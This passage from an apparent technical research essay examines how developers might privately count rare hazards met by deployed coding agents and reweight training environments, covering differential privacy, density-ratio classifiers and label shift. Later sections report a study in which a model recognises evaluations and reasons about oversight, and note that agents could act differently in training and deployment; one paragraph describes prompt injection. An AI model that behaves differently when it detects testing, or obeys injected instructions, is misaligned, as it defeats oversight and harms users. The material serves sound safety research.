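Things are very different if users don't trust the counter. Each user then has to randomize their own answer before sending it. At $\varepsilon=1$, a user tells the truth with probability $t=e/(1+e)\approx 0.731$ and gives the opposite answer otherwise. The counter can correct for the false answers with Rogan and Gladen's formula, setting sensitivity and specificity both to 0.731. The corrected count has a standard deviation of

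$$\frac{\sqrt{N\,t(1-t)}}{2t-1}=\frac{\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times 0.197}}{0.462}\approx 960 .$$

The developer would be trying to count ten users when the error in the count is 960 users. To measure this rate to within 20%, the survey would need about 230 billion users.

Google has worked on getting the small error without asking users to trust its staff. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system in which phones encrypt their data so that only approved, published programs can decrypt it. Those programs run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server's processor that the operator can't inspect, and release only noisy totals. Attackers can sometimes learn secrets from such hardware through timing or patterns of memory use. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) adds encryption that lets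 the server sum the answers without decrypting any single one.

### One heavy user

The calculation above used one record per user, but real users have many sessions. Guaranteeing privacy for a whole user therefore requires a cap on how many sessions each user can add to the count. If the cap is $C$, removing one user can change the count by up to $C$, so the noise has to be $C$ times as large.

Suppose a million sessions contain 200 disguised production databases. Fifty customers met one each, and another customer's nightly job met the same one 150 times. At $\varepsilon=1$ per customer, the developer's options look like this:

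| Cap per customer | Count before noise | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 51 | 1.4 |
| 10 sessions | 60 | 14 |
| 150 sessions | 200 | 212 |

A low cap leaves out most of the cases, and a high cap adds too much noise to count them accurately, so no cap recovers the figure of 200 sessions. The developer can learn very accurately how many customers have met the hazard, but the training weight depends on the number of sessions. Using the customer count of 51 would set the weight about four times too low.

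Cheu and colleagues describe the same tradeoff, and their system chooses the cap automatically. It sets aside a random part of the data, privately estimates the 83rd percentile of users' contributions from it, and uses that estimate as the cap for the rest. This method is sensible for ordinary usage statistics, but it would choose a cap of 1 for the 51 customers here.

Many published systems protect single records instead of whole users, which gives much weaker protection to a user with many conversations. If each conversation is protected at $\varepsilon=1$, a user's 20 conversations together can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is no protection in practice.

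### Discovering categories and fixing them in advance

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is Google's attempt to do what Clio does, but with a formal privacy guarantee. It uses a private version of k-means to find the centers of groups of conversations. It then adds noise to each group's size and skips the group if the noisy size is below a threshold. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model call writes the group's description from the top keywords, without seeing any conversation. The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons of the separate steps.

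The researchers ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured what share of a non-private system's topics it also found. With an $\varepsilon$ of 10 for grouping and 5 for keywords, Urania produced about 3,700 groups and covered 72% of the topics. When the values were 2 for grouping and 1 for keywords, it produced about 300 groups and covered 8%. Even lowering the values from 10 and 5 to 8 and 4 reduced coverage to 46%, although the number of summaries fell by only 11%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private grouping systematically leaves out some kinds of conversation, but they can't tell which kinds from their tests.

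The summaries from the strictest privacy setting omitted most of the topics, but a language model acting as judge still preferred them to the non-private ones 64% of the time. A developer who checked only whether the summaries read well wouldn't notice the missing topics.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that Google has since applied Urania to user requests to its Nano Banana image model. Private usage statistics are therefore used in practice, at least for finding common trends.

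Systems that discover their own categories need a threshold because the name of a category can itself reveal something. If "resets a database at a dental clinic in Ohio" appears in the results, somebody did that, whatever number stands next to it. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, give the threshold for one common method as

$$\tau = 1+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. With $\sigma=5$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, the threshold is about 25. A category with ten users would then have less than a 1 in 500 chance of appearing. If the analyst splits the same privacy budget over five attributes with three levels of detail each, as Chen and colleagues' method would, the threshold rises to about 100.

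A counter doesn't need a threshold if its hazard is chosen in advance. The developer writes a label such as "agent was about to reset a live database that looked like a test copy" before seeing any data, so the label reveals nothing about the users. The system publishes a number for that hazard even if the true count is zero, and a true count of ten users is published as ten, give or take 1.4. Fixed counters therefore solve the suppression problem for hazards that someone has thought of.

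The Google system described by Lagzdin and Ramage already works this way in the Recorder app on Pixel phones. A small language model sorts transcripts into categories such as business meetings and notes to self, and Google receives a noisy count for each category at $\varepsilon=1$ per user. The counts cover only people who turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, so the problem of excluded records remains. The published example shows the relative sizes of broad topics and doesn't test how well the system counts something rare.

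The developer also has to think of the hazards to count. SHIP, a system from Chen and colleagues, partly solves this problem. It first discovers categories privately, then has a language model suggest others from general knowledge of the subject, and sorts the remaining records into the combined list. On real chatbot conversations, an AI agent answered factual questions about the data 12.7 percentage points more accurately, on average, with SHIP's output than with that of the best earlier method. A model could presumably suggest hazards in the same way without seeing any customer's logs, but it would still miss the ones nobody expects.

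### What fixed counters cost

A developer would want many counters. If each user can add to only one of them, each of a thousand counters needs no more noise than a single counter would. If a user can add one to each of up to five counters, the noise has to be five times as large, with a standard deviation of about 7. Even with the smaller amount of noise, about five of 1,000 counters for hazards that never happened would show a count of 5 or more, so a developer shouldn't build a training environment based on one such count.

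Repeated counting also uses up the privacy budget. Counting the same users every week at $\varepsilon=1$ gives a total $\varepsilon$ of up to 52 over a year under the simplest accounting rule. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would raise the noise in each weekly count to a standard deviation of about 74. Since training weights don't need weekly updates, the developer would do better to count once over the whole year.

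Computing power is less of an obstacle. According to slides from a 2026 USENIX conference, Google's production workloads process up to roughly 100,000 inputs in a batch. Ten batches of that size from different users would cover a million sessions and about 200 disguised databases. With one session from each user, the combined noise would have a standard deviation of about 4.

Detector error is much harder to deal with. Noise of 1.4 is tiny compared with the roughly 5,000 false alarms per million sessions in the earlier example. Labeling records by hand would correct for them, but privacy rules often forbid people to read the records, as they did in Anthropic's study of agents. In Google's system, nobody can look at the data from a single device. The developer can check the detector on records from people who consent, but then has to assume that it makes mistakes equally often on everyone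 else's.

For the disguised database, software on the customer's side may be able to get around this by comparing the database's address with the customer's list of live servers. It could then send back an encrypted yes or no for the private total. The check wouldn't need a language model or a human reader. Customers who refuse to share their conversations might agree to share a single noisy count.

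Gascón and Raykova describe a similar approach for Android's SafetyCore, a service that helps phones detect unwanted content. Google will use private totals to measure how often the detectors on people's phones are right, without seeing the content that set them off. They report no results, so it is too early to say how well such counters work for rare events.

### Fitting a training set to private usage

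All of this produces frequencies, which the developer still has to turn into a training set. The closest published method is in Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*. Developers often train chatbots on real users' instructions and pay people to write or rate the answers, which exposes the instructions to those workers. Yu and colleagues replace them with synthetic instructions that occur with about the same frequencies as the real ones:

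1. They fine-tune a language model on 180,000 real instructions, limiting the influence of each one and adding noise to every update. They then have the model write a million synthetic instructions.
2. They sort the synthetic instructions into $K$ groups with k-means. This has no privacy cost, because the instructions are already private.
3. Each real instruction casts one vote for the group it most resembles.
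4. They add random noise to each group's total, with a standard deviation of 10 in the main experiments.
5. They draw synthetic instructions from each group in proportion to its noisy total.

The last step is a form of importance weighting. It keeps each synthetic instruction in group $j$ with probability proportional to $\tilde h_j/m_j$, where $\tilde h_j$ is the group's noisy total and $m_j$ is the number of synthetic instructions in the group. This ratio is the training weight computed for whole groups.

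Matching the frequencies cost almost no privacy, raising $\varepsilon$ only from 5.94 to 5.98, and it made a clear difference. The researchers compared the synthetic and real sets with a similarity score called MAUVE, which has a maximum of 1. The score rose from 0.912 to 0.975, whereas a public collection of instructions scored 0.124. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a model trained on the public collection:

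| Training instructions | $\varepsilon$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real, no privacy protection | none | 68.9% |
| Real, with noise added during training | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, frequencies not matched | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, frequencies matched | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, frequencies matched | 5.98 | 67.8% |

The matched set with $\varepsilon=2.91$ did better than the unmatched set with twice the $\varepsilon$, so matching the frequencies helped more than loosening the privacy guarantee. In a reinforcement learning experiment with a smaller model, matched synthetic instructions produced about the same learning curves as real ones, and the public collection did worse. These results are good evidence that realistic frequencies help in general, but they measure average performance on everyday requests, and the privacy guarantee covers single instructions rather than users.

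The number of groups is a tradeoff between noise and detail. With 180,000 votes and 1,000 groups, the average group gets 180 votes, and the noise is about 6% of that. The noise would be 11% with 2,000 groups and under 1% with 100, but each of the 100 groups would mix together many kinds of request. Yu and colleagues tried values in this range and found that the similarity score first rose with the number of groups, then leveled off or fell.

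Estimates for rare hazards are poor even if each hazard has its own group. A hazard in 1 of 5,000 instructions gets 36 votes, give or take 10, which is tolerable. A hazard in 1 of 50,000 gets about 4 votes with the same noise, so its total is negative about 36% of the time, and the method then drops it from the training set. Otherwise, the method usually includes too many examples of it. On average across all these cases, the hazard's share is about 1.7 times its true value.

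A rare hazard would more probably share a group with similar harmless requests. Resampling would then correct the group's size, but the hazard's share of the group would stay the same as in the generator's output. If the generator never produced an example of the hazard, resampling couldn't add one, so the method needs shared support, as ordinary weighting does.

An agent developer could sort existing training environments into groups instead of generating synthetic text. Each real session would count as one vote for the group it most resembles, and the noisy totals would supply the deployment frequencies. Databases that look like test copies occur in 1 of 20 sessions, so 180,000 sessions would give 9,000 votes with an error of only about 10.

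But the live databases and the real test copies would be in the same group. That group makes up 14.5% of training episodes, so the developer would give every episode in it a weight of about 0.35. This leaves the ratio of live databases to test copies unchanged, so the agent would still learn that 69% of such databases are live, when the true figure is 0.4%. To correct this, the developer needs separate counts of the two kinds, which for this hazard have to come from the customers.

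## Can a classifier supply the weights without a count?

A domain classifier seems to make counting unnecessary. The developer trains a model to tell whether each record came from deployment or training, then converts the model's output into a weight. The developer doesn't have to define a hazard or label any sessions. The method also suits situations that differ in dozens of respects at once, such as programming language, tools, permissions and codebase size, where a list of categories would be too long.

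### From a score to a weight

Pool $n_D$ deployment examples with $n_T$ training examples, and let $x$ be the features that describe a situation. On average, $n_D\,p(x)$ of the examples with those features come from deployment and $n_T\,q(x)$ come from training. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such an example comes from deployment is

$$s(x)=\frac{n_D\,p(x)}{n_D\,p(x)+n_T\,q(x)}.$$

Dividing $s$ by $1-s$ cancels the denominator, and solving for $p/q$ gives the training weight:

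$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{n_T}{n_D}\cdot\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}.$$

A classifier trained with the usual logistic loss estimates $s(x)$, so the developer needs only its score. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, credit the idea to a 1998 paper by Qin. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the same conversion to runs by language-model agents. At each step, a logistic regression separates two classes of run by their scores so far. A few hundred examples were enough to make the ratios useful, but this is a much easier problem than comparing whole codebases.

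In practice the method takes six steps:

1. Describe every situation by features that exist before the agent acts.
2. Draw examples from both sides. Equal numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but the factor $n_T/n_D$ allows for any sizes.
3. Divide the examples into, say, five folds. Train the classifier on four folds and score the fifth, then rotate until every example has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it.
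4. Check calibration. Among held-out examples with scores near 20%, about 20% should come from deployment.
5. Convert the scores into weights and limit the extreme ones.
6. Rescale the weights so that they average 1 over the training examples, and check that the weighted training mix reproduces known facts about deployment, such as the share of sessions in Python.

The folds matter because a flexible classifier can memorize its training examples and give them scores close to 0 or 1. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, also use folds to fit their density ratios. For the last step, *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) recommends the same rescaling and a similar reweighting check.

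Limiting small weights as well as large ones can make oversampled hazards count too much. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, discard examples whose estimated ratio is above a threshold, which doesn't affect oversampled hazards because their weights are tiny. Liu and Guo's method limits the logarithm of the ratio in both directions. If the limit were 5, no weight could fall below $e^{-5}$, or 0.0067, and the disguised production database would count more than three times as much as it should.

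### Why the classifier should get only the starting situation

The classifier's features should cover the request, the codebase, the tools and the permissions, and leave out everything the old agent did next. A classifier trained on full logs would give a weight near zero to any mistake the old agent never made, just as weighting whole trajectories does. It might also learn to recognize the old agent's habits, such as how it words its comments, that are unrelated to how common the situation is.

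There is a statistical reason too. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, write the ratio for a whole trajectory as a product,

$$w(x_0,\dots,x_T)=\frac{p(x_0)}{q(x_0)}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{t-1})}{q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})},$$

in which the first factor compares the starting situations and every other factor compares one step. If the one-step ratios are independent and each has a mean square of 1.1, the product of 50 of them has a mean square of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. The weights then vary so much that 100,000 episodes give about as much information as 850 equally weighted ones. After 500 steps, they give less than a single episode would. The first factor is the only one the developer wants, and it doesn't grow with the length of the session.

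Williams and colleagues make a similar cut when they simulate deployment, so that the new model responds to the situation without copying the old model's response. The developer can still use later turns to label the starting situation, as long as it keeps them out of the classifier's input.

Because of this cut, the classifier can't supply weights for hazards that the agent itself creates along the way.

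### The running example

Take 100,000 deployment sessions and 100,000 training episodes. The sessions contain about 20 disguised production databases and the episodes contain 10,000. What the classifier makes of them depends on whether its features include the database's true status:

| Features include | Group | Deployment examples | Training examples | Correct score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
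| True status | Disguised live database | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| True status | Real test copy | 4,980 | 4,480 | 52.6% | 1.11 |
| Only what the agent can see | Both together | 5,000 | 14,480 | 25.7% | 0.35 |

A classifier that sees only what the agent sees gives every lookalike the same weight of 0.35, as grouping sessions privately did, so the agent's odds stay wrong. The developer again has to get the true status of deployed databases from customers.

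Even with the true status, a small error in the classifier's score can double the weight, as when it gives 0.4% instead of 0.2%. If the classifier only has to separate the hazard from everything else, that error raises its average logistic loss by about 0.005%, so it would not be noticeable in training or in an accuracy figure. A calibration check has to rely on the same 20 deployment hazards, and a count of 20 has an exact 95% interval of about 12 to 31, which puts the weight anywhere from 0.0012 to 0.0031.

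Using a classifier doesn't remove the need for a count. If the classifier has a yes-or-no feature for the hazard, the best score it can learn is the number of deployment hazards divided by the number of all hazards in the pool. Without such a feature, it scores hazards by their resemblance to other examples, most of them harmless, and will tend to give hazards weights similar to those of the examples they resemble.

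A larger deployment sample of a million sessions would contain about 200 hazards, which reduces the relative error from 22% to 7%. The correct score rises to 1.96%, and the factor $n_T/n_D$, now one tenth, brings the weight back to 0.002. A developer who forgot that factor would get a weight of 0.02.

### When the two sides are easy to tell apart

All of this assumes that the classifier has to rely on how common each situation is, but it can usually tell training from deployment by easier cues. Training environments come from a small number of templates, with tidy file names and clear instructions, while real codebases contain abandoned scripts and half-finished migrations.

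Let $z$ be the situation and $u$ the style in which the record presents it. The full ratio then has two parts:

$$w(z,u)=\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\cdot\frac{p(u\mid z)}{q(u\mid z)}.$$

The developer wants the first part. Suppose every staged hazard uses a style that only 1 in 1,000 real hazards share, while the other training tasks look entirely natural. The second part is then 0.001 for the hazard, which lowers the hazard's weight from 0.002 to 0.000002. The classifier has made no error, because the rest of the hazard's weight belongs to natural-looking examples that the training set doesn't contain.

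If the styles don't overlap, the data can't determine a ratio. *Local Support Learning* (2026) gives an example with one sample spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 separates them perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer one. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (2025) studies models in which the logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of features. If the average features of one sample lie outside the region spanned by the other sample, the fitting loss can keep falling indefinitely, so there is no best estimate.

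The method can also fail when the two sides do overlap. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, drew 10,000 samples each from a broad bell curve and from one a million times narrower. Their model had only one parameter and could represent the true ratio exactly, but the fitted value was far from the correct one. A classifier can separate such samples almost perfectly even when its estimate of the ratio is poor, so improving the estimate barely lowers the loss. Over the range they tested, an exponential increase in data reduced the error only linearly.

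Rhodes and colleagues call this the density-chasm problem. They observed it when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions exceeded about 20 nats. At 20 nats, a typical example from one distribution is roughly $e^{20}$, or 485 million, times as probable under that distribution as under the other.

### How recognizable are staged situations?

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that artificial situations are very easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce trajectories in real conversations, in simulated deployments and in six kinds of traditional evaluation, including coding benchmarks, a mathematics exam and tests for scheming. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full trajectory and classified it as production traffic or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories from each kind of traditional evaluation as evaluations, but only 5.38%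 of those from production conversations.

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of its false alarms in production came from people testing the model informally or asking for help with school assignments.

The researchers didn't estimate density ratios, but their figures allow a rough inference. Imagine that training environments are as recognizable as the evaluations at the lower end of that range, and that the detector's verdict is the only feature. The weights would be

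$$w(\text{flagged})=\frac{0.0538}{0.989}\approx 0.054,\qquad w(\text{not flagged})=\frac{0.9462}{0.011}\approx 86.$$

The 1.1% of training episodes that pass as real would then carry 95% of the total weight, and 100,000 episodes would be equivalent to about 1,200 equally weighted ones. If the detector flagged every training episode, no episodes would be left to carry that 95%, and the shared-support condition would fail.

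This inference may overstate how separable the two sides are, because training environments may be more realistic than evaluations and the detector read whole trajectories, including the model's own actions. It may also understate it, because nobody trained the detector on labelled examples from the two sides, as a developer would train a domain classifier. The detector's verdict alone accounts for a divergence of about 4 nats, which is well short of 20, but further features can only add to it.

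Simulated deployments, which start from real conversations, did much better. Their detection rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate. By the same arithmetic, the weights would range at most from about 0.4 to 1.1, and 100,000 episodes would have an effective sample size of at least 94,000.

Recognizable environments cause a second problem, because an agent can use the same cues as the classifier. In the two groups of alignment evaluations, 62% to 76% of GPT-5.2's trajectories contained reasoning about the oversight process, compared with 0.12% in production. An agent that can tell training from deployment might learn separate odds of meeting a hazard in each. Correct training weights would then fix its behavior in training but might not change its behavior in deployment.

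### Making simulated tools more realistic

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each step depends on files, servers and earlier commands. For a second experiment, Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. GPT-5.5 continued each one from a shared starting point, while GPT-5.4 simulated its tools' responses. A third model had to identify which continuation was real and which was simulated.

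At first, the simulated version passed as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command could get its original result;
- the codebase as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

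With all four, the rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge was only guessing. The researchers had also spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions, so the judge was not easy to fool.

For density ratios, the first figure implies that tool responses alone could separate the two sides in most cases. The second implies that the style part of the ratio can come close to 1, at least as measured by this judge. This is also an inference, because the judge made pairwise choices and gave no calibrated probabilities.

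The result is also very weak evidence about rare hazards. If 1 in 5,000 real sessions had a live database and the simulator never produced one, a judge that spotted every real trajectory with a live database would lower the pass rate by only 0.01 percentage points. A simulator can therefore score near 50% without ever producing the hazard.

Still, the experiment suggests a better way to build training environments. A developer could start from real sessions whose owners have agreed to it, copy the codebase, and change only whether the database is live. The staged hazards would then share the style of real work, and the training mix would match the original sessions in everything except the hazard. But the developer would hardly need a classifier, because the only unknown weight would be the hazard's, and estimating it requires a count.

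### Leaving out the style

If the environments already exist, the developer can instead keep the style out of the features. A language model could reduce each record to a short description, such as "has write access to one database, whose name suggests a test copy; user is offline". Let $\phi$ be that description. The ratio for descriptions is the average of the full ratio over the training examples that share the description:

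$$\frac{p(\phi)}{q(\phi)}=\mathbb{E}_q\left[w(x)\mid \phi(x)=\phi\right].$$

Averaging over file names and formatting makes the weights much less extreme, and it is harmless if those details affect neither the consequences nor the right action. But averaging over whether the database is live produces the useless 0.35 in the table above. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which details matter, and that decision is most of what defining a hazard involves.

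Describing the records can bring the staged and deployment sets closer only if the descriptions discard information. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out that any one-to-one transformation leaves the ratio unchanged, so re-encoding the records doesn't help. The descriptions can also reveal which records were staged. If staged codebases are always small, "a repository with three files" identifies them as well as a template would.

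### Telescoping ratios

Rhodes and colleagues' own remedy for the density chasm is to cross it in small steps. They create intermediate data sets between the two sides, train a classifier on each neighboring pair, and multiply the results:

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\cdots\frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}.$$

Here $p_0$ is deployment and $p_m$ is training. Each classifier has to learn the ratio accurately because its two data sets are similar and therefore hard to tell apart. To create the intermediate sets, the researchers pair a random deployment example with a random training example. They take a weighted combination of the two if the data is numerical, or copy some features from one and the rest from the other if it is discrete. In their experiments, this gave accurate estimates when the two distributions differed by more than 30 nats, where a single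 classifier fails.

For a coding agent, the mixed examples might combine a customer's codebase with a staged request. Many of the requests would refer to files that don't exist in the codebase, and a classifier could use that to identify the mixed examples. Errors in the ratios also multiply. If each of ten ratios is 10% too high, their product is about 2.6 times the correct value. Rhodes and colleagues also note that each classifier trains on data from its own part of the chain, but the developer has to apply all of them to the same example. They leave this problem open, though it caused no trouble in their tests.

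*Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds* (Kimura and Bondell, 2024) shows that simple mixtures follow one particular path between the two distributions, and reports better results with other paths. In one of its tests, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 reduced the mean error only from 35.4 to 34.1. Telescoping addresses the distance between the distributions but not the shortage of examples, since a sample with 20 deployment hazards still has 20 however many steps are used.

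### What the theory guarantees

Theory about these estimates used to assume that the ratio has a known upper limit or a simple formula. Newer results drop the upper limit. One approach replaces the plain ratio $w$ with a relative ratio, which compares deployment with a mixture of the two sides:

$$r=\frac{w}{\alpha w+(1-\alpha)},\qquad w=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,r}{1-\alpha r}.$$

However large $w$ becomes, $r$ stays below $1/\alpha$. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) shows that the plain ratio quickly explodes as two bell curves move apart, while the relative ratio remains bounded and is easier to estimate. In their work on unbounded ratios, Liu and colleagues estimate $r$, limit it, and convert it back to $w$. Another paper, Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, fits neural networks directly. The main results need these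 conditions:

| Source | Method | Conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adil and Błasiok | Logistic regression | Both sides belong to one exponential family with $D$ parameters and are at most $B$ apart | A deployment average within $\varepsilon$ from about $B^4D\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples |
| Xu and colleagues | Neural networks | Very large ratios are exponentially rare; ratio is locally smooth | Close to the best possible rate |
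| Liu and colleagues | Relative ratio with kernels | Ratio has finite moments above the second; relative ratio has smoothness $\iota\ge 1/2$ | Error shrinks at close to $n^{-\iota/(2\iota+1)}$ if all moments are finite |
| Liu and Guo | Boosted decision trees | Extreme ratios and inputs are exponentially rare; log ratio has smoothness $\alpha$; each tree achieves a fixed share of the remaining improvement | Excess risk shrinks at about $N^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ with $d$ features |

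These rates are slow for agents. With a smoothness of 1, halving the excess risk in Liu and Guo's result takes about four times as much data with two features and about 2,000 times as much with 20. *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) proves that no method can achieve a faster rate for any combination of sample sizes if smoothness is the only assumption. Under Adil and Błasiok's upper bound, halving the error takes 256 times as much data, though real performance may be much better.

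Liu and colleagues also find that estimating the ratio can take far more data than the task the ratio is used for. At the lowest smoothness they allow, the number of unlabelled examples must grow as the square of the number of labelled ones for the best rates to hold. Ignoring constants, 10,000 scored episodes would require 100 million unlabelled records from deployment and another 100 million from training. Deployment logs may be that large, but few developers could generate that many training environments.

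The smoothness condition is doubtful for hazards. It requires similar situations to have similar ratios, but a disguised live database and a test copy are nearly identical and have weights of 0.002 and 1.11. Most of this theory is also about preventing enormous weights, whereas an oversampled hazard has a tiny one. Doubling that weight from 0.002 to 0.004 adds at most about 0.0006 to the root-mean-square error over the training mix, so a guarantee about overall error would do little to rule out such a mistake.

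Liu and Guo's choice of loss is somewhat better in this respect. Their trees minimize

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-f(x)/2}\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[e^{f(x)/2}\right],$$

where $f$ is the estimated logarithm of the ratio. With just the hazard and everything else to separate, doubling the hazard's weight raises this loss by about 0.03%, six times the relative increase in logistic loss. The sampling error from 20 hazards remains.

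Xu and colleagues conclude that if very large ratios are rare enough, a model trained without weights also does well in deployment. In their simulations, it sometimes beat a model weighted by the true ratio. But this requires the outcome to depend on the visible features in the same way in training and in deployment. A lookalike database breaks that condition, because it is far more likely to be live in training than in deployment. A different method exists for cases like this, where the frequency of a hidden class has changed.

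### Label shift

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts with a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, but one January the model diagnoses it in 5% of patients. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, it must have become more common. This is label shift, in which the classes change in frequency but examples of each class look the same as before.

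The method needs labelled training examples, unlabelled deployment examples, and any predictor that sorts examples into the classes. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of training examples that the predictor puts in class $i$ and that really belong to class $j$. Let $m_i$ be the share of deployment examples that it puts in class $i$. If appearances haven't changed, the predictor makes the same mistakes on both sides, so

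$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j=m_i .$$

This is a set of linear equations whose solution is the training weights. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hazardous situations and 0.5% of harmless ones. Hazards make up 10% of training, so the equations are

$$\begin{aligned}0.08\,w_1+0.0045\,w_0&=0.00516\\ 0.02\,w_1+0.8955\,w_0&=0.99484\end{aligned}$$

if the detector flags 0.516% of deployment sessions. The solution is $w_1\approx 0.002$ for hazards and $w_0\approx 1.11$ for everything else, and nobody had to label a deployment session.

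With two classes, this is Rogan and Gladen's correction in another form. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists had the idea first, in 1966. The method therefore has the same problem with rare hazards. In a million sessions, the detector would raise about 5,160 flags, give or take 72, of which only 160 would be real. Even if the detector's error rates were known exactly, the estimated weight would have a relative error of 45%.

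Labels for the training side are at least free, since the developer planted the hazards. But that makes the result depend on how well staged hazards imitate real ones. The next table shows what happens if the developer measures the detector's error rates in training and they are different in deployment:

| Detector in deployment | Sessions flagged | Estimated weight | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
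| Same as in training | 0.516% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Catches 40% of hazards, not 80% | 0.508% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| False alarms in 1% of harmless sessions, not 0.5% | 1.016% | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| False alarms in 0.4% of harmless sessions | 0.416% | −0.011 | 0.002 |

A detector that has learned to recognize the template might catch every staged hazard and no real ones. The estimated weight would then be zero or below, as though the hazard never occurred. Real harmless sessions are also messier than staged ones and may cause more false alarms, which are the more damaging error, as the third row shows.

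*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two versions of the method that are more stable. One penalizes weights for differing from 1, and the other fits the class frequencies by maximum likelihood. The penalty suits this problem poorly because a weight of 1 leaves the distorted training mix unchanged. Moving a hazard's weight from 0.002 towards 1 therefore brings back some of the timidity that the weights were meant to remove.

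Lipton and colleagues prove a bound that shows when the method can work at all. With $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled examples in $k$ classes, the squared error of the weights is at most

$$\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $C$. The better the predictor separates the classes, the larger $\sigma$ is. If it can't separate two of them, $\sigma$ is zero and the method is invalid.

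For a hazard that leaves visible signs, such as a user's edits in the middle of a task, $\sigma$ can be comfortably large. For the disguised database, it is zero. Among lookalikes, 69% of those in training are live, and any detector that works from appearance flags live databases and test copies equally often. Both equations then reduce to

$$0.69\,w_{\text{live}}+0.31\,w_{\text{test}}=1 .$$

The correct weights within this group, about 0.006 and 3.2, satisfy this condition, but so do two weights of 1, which would leave the training mix unchanged. More deployment data can't show which pair is correct. Replacing the detector's yes-or-no answers with probabilities wouldn't help either, because the detector would give both kinds of database the same probability.

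## Do past frequencies hold for a new agent?

Counts, noisy totals and density ratios all come from sessions with agents already in use. Training weights should match what the next agent will meet, which may differ. In the running example, 1 session in 20 involves a lookalike database and 1 lookalike in 250 is live, which gives the exposure rate of 1 in 5,000. If either share changes, the old weights will be wrong, but the consequences depend on which one changed.

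### What can change

Suppose the next agent has a tool that opens databases directly, so lookalikes turn up in 1 of 10 sessions. The exposure rate doubles to 1 in 2,500 sessions. But 1 in 250 lookalikes is still live, so an agent should respond to a lookalike the same way as before.

Now suppose the tools stay the same, but the developer signs up thousands of small businesses that name their servers carelessly, and 1 in 40 lookalike servers is live. The expected harm of resetting a lookalike rises from the equivalent of 40 unnecessary questions to 250. Stopping until morning does as much harm as 200 unnecessary questions, so an agent whose user has gone home should stop, but one trained with the old weights would learn to reset the server.

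Permissions affect exposure too. An agent whose login can only read a live database can't wipe it. Once the customer grants write access, the same request in the same codebase becomes hazardous.

Some hazards come from people who want the agent to fail. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that agents are more likely to encounter such instructions on the open web, and can act on them only if they have the tools to do so. If a new agent resists last year's trick, attackers will probably use it less and try something else, so old logs may not give even a reliable upper limit on how often the agent will meet attacks. For these hazards, training over a range of rates seems easier to defend than weighting by any single estimate.

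### When the agent's own conduct changes the rate

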